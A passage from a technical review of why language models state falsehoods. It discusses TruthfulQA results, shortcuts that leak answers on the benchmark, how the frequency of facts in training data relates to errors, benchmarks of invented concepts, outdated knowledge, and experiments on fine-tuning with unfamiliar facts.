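| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 0.284 |

The share of true answers fell by 16.6 percentage points from the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, but the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by 4 points. The share that were true but had little content fell from 22.8 percent to 2.2 percent. Roughly a fifth of informative answers were true at every model size. The larger models therefore made more false statements mostly because they gave informative answers more often. The kind of mistake may still have changed with size, since small models tend to produce irrelevant answers and large ones recognisable myths.

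A second test better supports the idea that larger models imitate misconceptions more closely. Lin and colleagues computed the probability each model assigned to true and false reference answers instead of having it write its own, so a model could not raise its score by abstaining. Larger models again did worse. In GPT-Neo/J, an openly available family similar to GPT-3, the model with 6 billion parameters scored 12 percent lower than the one with 125 million. No model did significantly better than random guessing.

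Filtering the questions against one model made that model look worse. Two equally good models might each answer half of a set of questions correctly, with no relation between their mistakes. If a researcher keeps only the questions that the first model gets wrong, the first scores zero and the second still scores 50 percent. On the unfiltered questions, GPT-3's truth score fell as the model grew to 6.7 billion parameters but was slightly higher at 175 billion, so the overall decline between those two sizes came entirely from the filtered questions.

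Filtering does not explain the rest of the decline, which also appears on unfiltered questions in the smaller GPT-3 models and in the largest GPT-Neo/J model, which was not used in the filtering. But the unfiltered questions are not a neutral sample, because the people who wrote them had already learned what kind of question fooled GPT-3.

Another possibility is that the models gave false answers because the questions were oddly worded. To check this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in a question to create a control question without the misconception. GPT-3 falsely answered that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly answered that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. On the control questions, larger models were more truthful in every model family. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. For example, under both wordings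 of one question, GPT-3 answered that goldfish have a three-second memory.

This is good evidence against grammar or phrasing as the main cause. It is weaker evidence for misconceptions in the training text, because changing a word also changes the subject. For example, one pair of questions asks what broomsticks and mops can be used for. GPT-3 answered that broomsticks can be used for flying. The benchmark scores this as false because it requires literal truth about the real world, but few adults believe it. The model may have continued the text as a story. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily rule out weaknesses related to meaning.

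### Answering without the question

Many researchers use TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test and show the model all the options at once. Alex Turner's *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) showed that the options often give away the answer. For example, "You will get warts" and "Warts will grow on you" mean the same thing, so neither can be the only correct option. The true option also often stands out because the false ones resemble one another. In theory, a simple procedure based on these patterns could answer 79.6 percent of the questions correctly without seeing the questions themselves, but Turner's implementation was correct on about two-thirds.

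The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer to each question. They found that models scored similarly on both versions, which suggests that the models had not relied much on the tricks. The same objection does not apply to the 2021 results, because Lin and colleagues scored each reference answer separately.

Two options can still differ in ways unrelated to the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer without seeing the question. It scored 83 percent on the revised test, where guessing gives 50. But a language model may correctly classify a statement such as "Vaccines cause autism" as false without the question, so part of that score could reflect factual knowledge.

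*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) removed that ambiguity by using a classifier with no knowledge of the world. The classifier used only six surface features of each answer, including its length, the number of negations and how much it hedged. It was right 68.9 percent of the time, or 62.5 percent without the count of negations. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, since "no" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception. Removing the pairs that most strongly followed the pattern left 476 pairs, on which the classifier was right only 52.2 percent of the time.

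To show how the cues can mislead, they also trained classifiers on language models' internal representations of TruthfulQA answers, then tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and extra length. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B was right 26.7 percent of the time after training on the full benchmark and 45 percent after training on the cleaned set. Training on TruthfulQA can thus teach a model to recognise a style instead of the truth. As Chandak and colleagues point out, an ordinary model taking the test does not necessarily use these cues.

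### Misconceptions in later models

Larger models are not always less truthful. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report results for newer models, including InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences, and models from Anthropic. Scores on the multiple-choice task rose again at the largest sizes. Anthropic's results are the best evidence of why. Its models had shown the same decline with size as GPT-3 until the company trained them to behave as if they had received a prompt that encouraged helpful, honest and harmless answers. Further training can therefore reverse the trend without repeating pretraining.

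The trend does not hold for all models, even among those that have had only pretraining. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared 63 such models from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell with size among the smaller models and rose with size among the larger ones. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in OPT to 7 billion in Falcon. Two families whose developers carefully selected the training text, Phi and Qwen3, showed no decline at any size. One would expect this if false text caused the decline, but Amin notes that other parts of the training recipe also changed between Qwen generations.

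The turning points are less certain than the paper's wording implies. For the Pythia family, Amin puts the turning point at 3.5 billion parameters, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, past the largest Pythia model at 12 billion. Amin also reports a correlation of −0.989 across all eight Pythia models between TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion on which larger models do better. With a negative correlation this strong, TruthfulQA scores are unlikely to have recovered much among the largest models.

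Absolute scores have risen too. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 61.1 percent for an instruction-tuned model on all 817 questions, using a measure labelled "Both". If "Both" means true and informative, the comparable figure for GPT-3 was at most 24 percent, although different graders may account for some of the gap. Greedy decoding and a temperature of 0.3 gave almost the same result, so random sampling explains few of the remaining errors. Prior exposure to the test may explain part of the improvement, since the questions have been public since 2021 and developers may have trained on them, deliberately or by accident. In the same study, a method trained partly on TruthfulQA data gained 7.5 points, but only 1 point when its training data came from elsewhere.

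Studies that use other misconceptions give mixed results. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 popular claims about psychology were true. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8 percent of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22 percent and GPT-4o accepted 24 percent. The human rates they used for comparison were 51 and 63 percent. But every claim on the list was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. A fairer test would include true claims that sound just as surprising.

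*When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) found the opposite for 28 items about autism. Models were wrong 44.8 percent of the time and people 36.2 percent. GPT-4, the best model, was wrong 41.6 percent of the time. Nearly a fifth of the human participants had a close relationship with an autistic person, which may have helped. The models did better than people on some widely debunked claims, such as the idea that screen use causes autism, and worse on claims about autistic people's empathy and schooling. A possible explanation is that the training text contained many corrections of the first kind of claim and few of the second, but the study did not measure this.

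### What the tests leave open

An error is an imitative falsehood only if the false answer is likely in the training text, and none of these studies counted how often the text contained it. A misconception being common among people is imperfect evidence that it is common in the text. For example, most pages that mention the goldfish's three-second memory may do so to correct it. In that case, a model may repeat the claim because it misses the context of the sentence it imitates, not because false passages outnumber true ones.

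The same gap makes improvement hard to explain. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that their models may have seen more text refuting the myths than supporting them, but most developers do not disclose their training data. Fine-tuning could also have taught the models to reject familiar myths without changing what they had learned about them. There is some evidence that the models had learned both the myths and the arguments against them. All four could write a passage explaining why a claim was a myth. When Koopman and Zuccon put that passage in the prompt, three of the models accepted none of the myths, and GPT-4o accepted 8 percent. The models often had the information needed for a correct answer even when they gave a wrong one.

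These tests also reveal little about chatbots that search the web, because such a chatbot can repeat false claims from a page it has just retrieved, whatever its training text contained. For knowledge stored in a model's weights, a direct test would add known amounts of false text during training. Koopman and Zuccon propose doing this with OLMo 2, a fully open model, by continuing its pretraining on passages that support or refute particular myths.

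## Comparing errors with the training text

Some developers publish the text they used to train a model, so researchers can check how often a claim appears in it. The basic method is to count the documents that state a fact, ask the model about it, and see whether accuracy rises with the count. Because people word the same fact in many ways, researchers usually count documents that mention two names together. For a question about where Dante was born, they count documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

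Surveys propose that rare facts are stored only weakly in the weights, and these counts can test that. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that simulations by Miao and Kearns support Kalai and Vempala's separate bound for facts missing from the text.

### Facts with few documents

The best-known study of this kind is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used a program to match each name in 2.1 terabytes of text to an encyclopedia entry, so that different names for the same person counted together. They did the same for two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, they then counted the documents that contained both the question's main name and the answer.

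The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly when the training text contained about 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent when it contained about 10,000. The GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern, as did both model families on Natural Questions.

The document counts are noisy. Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33 percent of the documents contained the answer and another 27 percent contained something relevant. But counting documents that mentioned both names predicted accuracy better than counting documents that mentioned one. Among questions whose two names occurred together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned just one of them did not predict accuracy, so fame alone does not explain the result.

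Larger models did better, but they improved slowly on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on these questions, more than five million times its actual size. (The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example.) Such a long extrapolation from one family of models is weak evidence about models with better training data or methods.

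### Whether rarity causes the errors

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are harder by measuring how accurately people answered Natural Questions when they could read the relevant Wikipedia text. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training text. GPT-Neo models showed the same trend when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. The models therefore did badly on questions about rare facts because they lacked the information or could not recall it, not because the questions were harder to understand.

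Kandpal and colleagues also tested causation by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. Before the second training run, they took 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts and deleted every relevant document, which removed about 30 percent of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, because the first model already did poorly on them. No other study discussed in this section deleted the documents behind particular facts and trained a new model.

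The second model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted. To separate the effect of deletion from that of shorter training, they would also have needed to compare the models on questions whose documents remained. Even so, a slight overall decline seems unlikely to explain a large drop in accuracy that appeared mainly on questions that had lost many documents. The experiment is good evidence that models need relevant documents to answer such questions. It is weaker evidence of how much accuracy improves from 10 documents to 1,000, for example, because the researchers always deleted all of a question's relevant documents.

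A fact that appears in 1,000 documents usually also appears in many different wordings, so a document count does not show whether the repetition or the variety helps. A rare fact may have only one poor source, so the benchmark's accepted answer could be wrong. The scoring also required an exact match with an accepted answer, so it did not distinguish a false answer from an abstention.

### Words that often occur together

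Document counts can also help explain which wrong answer a model gives. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) tested GPT-Neo and GPT-J on 41 kinds of facts, such as birthplaces and owners of companies. Both models were trained on the Pile, an open 800-gigabyte collection of text. For each fact, Kang and Choi counted the documents that mentioned the subject together with each possible answer.

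GPT-J completed "Tim Mitchell was born in" with London instead of the correct answer, Detroit. His name appeared with London in 246 training documents and with Detroit in 19. The model also named Google as the owner of Bell Labs instead of Nokia. Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744.

In 38 percent of GPT-J's errors, the model's answer occurred with the subject more often than the correct answer did. A preference for answers that often occur with the subject cannot explain the other 62 percent. For facts whose correct answer hardly ever occurred with the subject, the model's answer was the more frequent one in 95 percent of errors, but part of that rise is automatic, because nearly any other answer that occurs with the subject will be more common than the correct one. Better evidence for the preference is that GPT-J's wrong answers on these facts appeared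 on average in 26 percent of the documents about the subject, so they were not random guesses.

Relying on co-occurrence often gives the right answer, which makes it a plausible case of shortcut learning. When the choice was limited to answers of the right kind, a rule that always picked the candidate found most often with the subject was right about 60 percent of the time, as often as GPT-J.

However, London and Google are very common names, so GPT-J may have preferred them regardless of how often they occur with Tim Mitchell or Bell Labs. *PretrainRL* (2026) illustrates this alternative with an imaginary example. If "Brand A shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue", a model may learn to complete "shoes are" with "red" regardless of the brand. The paper calls such imbalance the core source of factual hallucination, a much broader claim than Kang and Choi's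 results support.

Even after fine-tuning on a set of facts, GPT-Neo and GPT-J were still less accurate on those whose subject and answer rarely occurred together in the Pile. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, attribute this kind of difficulty to models' tendency during fine-tuning to learn which words occur together instead of the fact that connects them.

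Counts that ignore the connection between names predict errors poorly. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, 2025) searched the 1.3 trillion tokens behind the RedPajama models for short sequences of tokens from each question. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, a correctly answered question had a higher count than an incorrectly answered one only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The probability the model gave to its own answer predicted errors better.

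### Evidence from newer models

When a model's training text is secret, researchers have to estimate how often a fact appears in it. They can estimate this from other text collections, because different collections tend to cover the same facts. Kandpal and colleagues examined five collections and found that the document counts for TriviaQA questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between collections.

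In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) used citation counts to estimate how often a scientific paper appears in training text. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight fields and asked for the authors. They scored each answer by combining the real and generated lists of names and calculating the share of names that appeared in only one list.

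This error rate exceeded 98 percent in all three models for papers with at most two citations. For the most cited papers, it was about 36 percent in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17 percent in Claude Sonnet 4.5. After adjusting for the number of authors, title length, year and field, each doubling of citations was still associated with about one-third lower odds of error. The study did not experimentally change how often a paper appeared in the training text, so other differences between famous and obscure papers could contribute.

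The results may help explain invented references, which are a difficulty for Kalai and Vempala's theory. Zhong and colleagues searched the open text behind OLMo 2 for paper titles together with their first authors. Papers with four or fewer citations, which made up 44 percent of the 1.92 million in the full collection, appeared close to zero times on average. The search missed references with slightly different formatting, but the low counts suggest that many publications are rarer in training text than Kalai and Vempala assumed.

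The instructions required a list of names and did not let the models abstain, so the error rates do not measure how often a chatbot would invent authors if it were allowed to say that it did not know. The instructions may also be why the models gave an average of 2.5 names for papers with a single author, 2.3 of them wrong.

Zhong and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to pick the correct author list from four. It did much better. Even for papers with at most two citations, its accuracy was 79 percent after a correction for guessing. The researchers conclude that the errors mostly reflect a failure to retrieve stored information. GPT-4o may instead have recognised the authors from their other work on the same subject. That would explain why accuracy fell when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, though it stayed far above chance.

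*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in OLMo 2. The study used another model to write multiple-choice questions about names that appeared exactly once in the training text. It reports that the models' answers on rare facts scored 54 percent, compared with 84 percent for a simple classifier that used the models' internal activations. The gap narrowed in larger models. If these findings hold up, a model can retain enough of a rare fact to recognise it but not enough to produce it reliably.

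### Concepts that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) measures how often models answer when they have no facts to recall, using questions about 62,411 invented concepts. Any substantive answer to these questions would be a fabrication.

Jung and Gonen created 36,901 of the made-up terms by altering real technical terms. For example, they combined parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and used it to turn "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". The other 25,510 were names of things such as events and creative works, made by joining a common pattern, such as "Battle for", to a less common word, such as "Wagner". They discarded every result that appeared in Dolma, an open collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

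They then asked whether each concept existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response abstained. For a sample of about 1,000 invented terms, the table gives the percentage of responses that did not abstain.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
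| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8 | 13.7 | 6.9 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 |

On the full benchmark, the rate ranged from 7.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 percent for Gemma 3 12B. The concepts were presumably absent from both models' training text, so the tenfold difference must come from something else, such as fine-tuning. Models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so their success came partly from abstaining more in general.

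Some of the fabrications are debatable. One invented term, "levamisole dermatitis", combines the name of a drug with the word for skin inflammation. A model could sensibly explain it as inflammation caused by the drug, but the benchmark would count this as a hallucination unless the model also expressed doubt. Jung and Gonen also examined 64 abstentions and found that 17 percent contained false or invented claims about related concepts.

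One study tested whether invented concepts can stand in for rare ones by comparing how often models abstained from answering questions about them, across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type. Abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with rates on real concepts that appeared at most 15 times in the Dolma corpus, but only 0.322 with rates on those that appeared at least 500 times. Models that readily answer questions about invented concepts therefore also tend to answer questions about rare real ones. But the study did not measure whether the answers about real concepts were correct in this comparison, so it does not show that models make false statements about rare and invented concepts equally often.

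### Outdated knowledge

A model's weights stay fixed after training unless developers update them, while officeholders, records and laws change. Developers therefore often state a cutoff date for the training text, and the model may have no information about later events. Facts that changed before the cutoff pose a different problem, because the training text contains both the old and the new version.

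Outdated facts can easily be more common in the training text than current ones. If most copies of a web page name a company's former chief executive, a model may repeat the old name for the same reason it repeats an imitative falsehood, even though each copy was true when it was written.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues showed in *Dated Data* (2024) that old versions of documents dominate some training collections. They gathered monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured the models' perplexity on each month's versions, which is lower when a model gives the text a higher probability. They call the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

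The training text of the RedPajama models included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models' effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in that text were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases contain many old copies. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their programs often miss copies that differ slightly. The developers of one Falcon model excluded Wikipedia's own site, but their text still contained copies from other sites, and the model's effective cutoff was around January 2020.

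A comparison of two Pythia models supports the idea that the balance between old and new versions of Wikipedia text in the training data determines a model's effective cutoff. The standard model trained on a collection that included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and its effective cutoff was that month. The other model trained on the same collection with duplicates removed, including the extra copies of Wikipedia, and its effective cutoff was earlier.

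Perplexity, however, measures how well a model predicts the whole text of a page, most of which may concern facts that have not changed. Cheng and colleagues did not ask the models questions, so they did not show how often an early effective cutoff leads to an outdated answer. A direct test would be to ask models about facts that changed on known dates and record whether each wrong answer had once been correct.

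Ye and colleagues asked OLMo 2 multiple-choice questions about events after 25 March 2025, which its training text could not have covered. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, answered about 44 percent of them correctly, compared with 80 to 83 percent of questions based on its training text. But the researchers had kept only questions that three OLMo 2 models had failed in every attempt without answer options, so the gap is probably larger than it would be on a typical set.

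The same model also had trouble judging whether its own answers about recent events were right. Its judgments were correct about 54 percent of the time, compared with 80 to 84 percent for the older material. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, showed the opposite pattern, so it is too early to state a general rule about how models respond to unfamiliar facts.

Searching the web can supply newer information, but *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out that a model may not recognise that a question depends on the date, or may retrieve incomplete results. Models face a similar problem with code when a software library changes its interface.

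Researchers disagree about whether an answer that used to be true is a hallucination. Alansari and Luqman count it as one, but *HalluLens* does not if the answer agrees with the training data, even if it is out of date. Liu and colleagues ask evaluators to specify a reference world, which suggests the practical solution of giving that world a date. If a user asks who runs a company now, naming the former chief executive is a factuality error, but the answer can be true if the model adds that its information dates from 2019.

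## Experiments that change the training data

An experiment can separate the effect of rarity from other differences between rare and common facts, which document counts alone can't do. If researchers train two copies of a model identically except for one feature of the data, and the copies' error rates differ by more than the variation between repeated runs, that feature caused the difference. Kandpal and colleagues did something close to this when they deleted documents and pretrained a model again. Most other experiments change only the fine-tuning data, which takes much less compute, or pretrain very small models.

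### New facts in fine-tuning

The sample answers used in supervised fine-tuning sometimes contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Suppose a model has no information about where Benedict is, and a training example gives the answer "Hubbard County". The model may learn the fact, but it may also learn to name a plausible place whenever it lacks the answer.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. To find out what the model already knew, they first asked it each question with ten different prompts, collecting one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 for each prompt. They called a fact "highly known" if every greedy answer was right, "maybe known" if only some were, "weakly known" if no greedy answer was right but at least one sampled answer was,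 and "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong. About 36 percent of the facts were unknown.

The researchers then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of facts the model did not already know, and tested the models trained on them on facts that appeared in none of the sets. Accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), when the model could reproduce most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown examples from the set made almost no difference to accuracy.

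Training continued to 50 epochs, by which time the model reproduced every example. When half the examples in the training set were unknown, test accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0 percent to 38.8 percent. Models trained on the same sets without the unknown examples lost very little accuracy, so long training alone does not explain the fall. The table shows test accuracy for models trained on only one category of fact.

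| Facts in the fine-tuning set | All questions, at peak | All questions, 50 epochs | Highly known facts, at peak | Highly known facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs on unknown facts, the model wrongly answered 44 percent of the questions that it had answered correctly with every prompt before fine-tuning. It also got worse at other kinds of question. For example, training on unknown locations could make it worse at saying who founded a company.

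Across all the mixed sets, test accuracy in percent was roughly

36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model had learned to reproduce, each divided by the size of the whole set. Learning the unknown half of a mixed set therefore costs about 4 points, which is close to the drop from 43.0 to 38.8.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) later found the same pattern in two Qwen 2.5 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. In the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the training set contained no new facts, accuracy stayed high.

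### Forgetting old facts

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that their model had learned to answer questions even when it didn't know the answers. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the cause is instead interference, in which storing a new fact alters the weights that hold old ones.

To compare the explanations, they taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model which countries invented places were in. Some of the names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the harm came from a general habit of guessing, both kinds of name should cause it equally. But after a million new facts, accuracy on facts the model already knew fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the identifiers. The model learned all the invented facts in both cases.

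Their explanation relies on the vector that represents each name inside the model. To a first approximation, a training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer for an old name by

change in score = effect on that answer × overlap between the two names' vectors.

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score the model gives "Greece" as the location of Milan, because it represents the two names similarly. In an experiment with 10,000 facts and four kinds of name, accuracy fell more when the names were more similar to real cities, from a loss of 2.1 points for the least similar kind to 10.3 points for the most similar.

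These results are strong evidence for interference, but they do not rule out learned guessing, because a model could learn to guess only when a name looks like a real place. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning, so their results do not cover questions it could never answer.

### Guessing on unfamiliar questions

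Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied those questions using Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They hypothesize that fine-tuning teaches a model a "blind guess" for questions it cannot answer, which is the response that gives the lowest average loss over all the unfamiliar training examples.

The first experiment changed which letters were correct in multiple-choice training questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and in the other, half were B and half were C. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly in both sets. On new unfamiliar questions, the probabilities from the model trained on the first set approached an even spread, while those from the model trained on the second moved towards B and C.

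The team then fine-tuned three models on TriviaQA. The first trained on the correct answer to every question. The second trained on data in which "I don't know" replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions. The third trained on data with the same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random. The second model abstained more often as questions became less familiar, while the third abstained at about the same rate on all questions. To learn when to abstain, a model therefore has to see "I don't know" paired with questions it cannot answer, rather than just see it more often.

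Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". At the point in training when accuracy peaked, the model answered 58.7 percent of test questions and was right on 61.8 percent of those. Wrong answers fell from 57 percent of all questions to about 22 percent, but correct answers also fell, from 43 percent to about 36 percent.

Many developers of small models fine-tune them on answers written by a larger model, which may know more. In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) tested whether this causes hallucination. They had LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters answer TriviaQA questions, replaced the wrong answers with "I don't know", and fine-tuned copies of the smaller model on each set of answers. After five epochs, the copy trained on the smaller model's answers got 426 of 17,524 test questions wrong, while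 the copy trained on the larger model's answers got 1,134 wrong. Across five comparisons, training on the larger model's answers increased wrong answers by 125 percent and correct answers by 11 percent on average.

The authors say this confirms the hypothesis, but they changed two things at once. The larger model made fewer mistakes, so its training set also contained fewer "I don't know" labels. After five epochs, the copy trained on that set abstained on 1,569 fewer questions, answering 861 more correctly and 708 more incorrectly. To separate the two effects, they would have needed the same number of "I don't know" labels in both sets.

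Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, held that number fixed and used ordinary instruction data. They split crowd-written answers into separate claims and questioned the pretrained Qwen3 4B to see which claims it could recall. They then built three training sets, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, that differed in how many of the claims the model could recall. After fine-tuning, they asked the models for biographies of 500 people. The table shows the results.

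| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

One model refused 214 times and another only 4, although both were trained on the same number of refusals. Kang and colleagues' hypothesis would explain this difference. If the training answers contain only known claims, refusals are the main response paired with missing knowledge. If the answers also contain unknown claims, the model learns to supply details when knowledge is missing.

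The model trained only on known claims was more accurate partly because it skipped people it had little information about, and it gave fewer correct facts overall. Going from 50 percent known claims to none made almost no difference, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a steady decline. The training answers were also shorter in the last set, averaging 12.6 claims compared with 16.5 in the first.

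### Repetition and memorising

Surveys list overfitting as a cause of hallucination, but memorising training examples and losing older knowledge are separate effects. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the model's accuracy fell by half a point after 50 epochs on highly known facts and by 11.7 points after 50 epochs on unknown facts. Repetition did little harm unless it made the model learn facts it had not known.

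New facts can cause hallucinations after fewer repetitions if they are concentrated in one type of fact. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the birth year, death year, university and subject of study of invented people. They then fine-tuned it for three epochs on questions about all four. When every fact of one type was new, for example every subject of study, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on the other types and on questions about the real world. A small number of new facts reduced accuracy much less if the training set also contained known facts of the same type.

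Models can also invent answers when no training text is repeated. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave six details, such as birthplace and employer. Each person appeared in many biographies, but no biography was repeated. They tested the model on wordings it had not seen for that person, so it could not do well just by memorising sentences.

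The model first learned how common each answer was overall, such as which universities had the most graduates. Its performance then stayed level for a long time before it began to learn facts about individuals. As soon as it began learning those facts, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people absent from the training data.

This is worse than ignorance. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 equally common universities. A model with no information about a person should give each one a probability of 1 percent, for a loss of −ln 0.01 = 4.6. If it concentrates its probability on a few wrong ones and gives the right one only 0.1 percent, the loss rises to 6.9. Unlike the uninformed birthday model in Kalai and colleagues' proof, Zucchet and colleagues' model was more confident about strangers than it should have been, though less confident than it was about people it had learned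 about.

Fine-tuning this model on new people quickly made it worse at recalling facts about the old ones. Most of the loss came in the first few hundred steps, when the model had learned very little about the new people. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on a subset of the old people caused no loss of this kind, which again suggests that new facts were the cause.

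### When one fact is much more common than another

Kang and Choi counted how often Tim Mitchell's name occurred with London and Detroit, but they could not change those counts. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on data in which they set the ratio between such counts themselves. They call it "knowledge overshadowing" when a common association suppresses a rarer one with similar wording. In their example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, as if the word "singer" were missing.

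They measure the effect as R = HR/RR. HR is the probability that the model gives the common answer to a prompt that calls for the rare one, and RR is the probability that it gives the common answer where that is correct. If these are 45 and 90 percent, R is 0.5. They report three relationships, each with the other two variables held constant:

R = α log(P/P꜀), R = β log(L/L꜀), R = γ log(S/S꜀).

- P is the number of training examples of the common association divided by the number of the rare one.
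- L is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare case, both in tokens.
- S is the size of the model.
- The other symbols are constants fitted to the results.

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the authors count one distinguishing token, "singer", and six shared ones, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. Seven more shared tokens would double L to 14 and raise R by β log 2. Doubling P raises R by α log 2, whether P goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit and HR cannot exceed 100 percent.

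To fit the formula, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, with imbalance ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. The training data contained no false statements, so the errors came from imbalance. They then used the fitted curves to predict errors in models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language. The predictions were off by an average of 8 percent of the actual rate. An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), also found that errors increase with imbalance and with the length of the dominant part of the prompt.

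The experiments show that imbalance can cause errors, and make it more plausible that the pattern in Kang and Choi's counts is causal. The claim that larger models make more of these errors is less likely to generalize. The pretraining data contained at most about 20 million tokens, compared with trillions for ordinary models, and random tokens have no meaning that could help a larger model tell two cases apart. The models compared also differed in design, not only in size. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models trained on real text answered more questions about rare facts correctly.

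### False claims in the training data

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the pretrained model's own answers, some of which contained false claims. To make the training data for another, they had the pretrained model expand its answers, removed every claim that evidence from Wikipedia did not support, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the rest.

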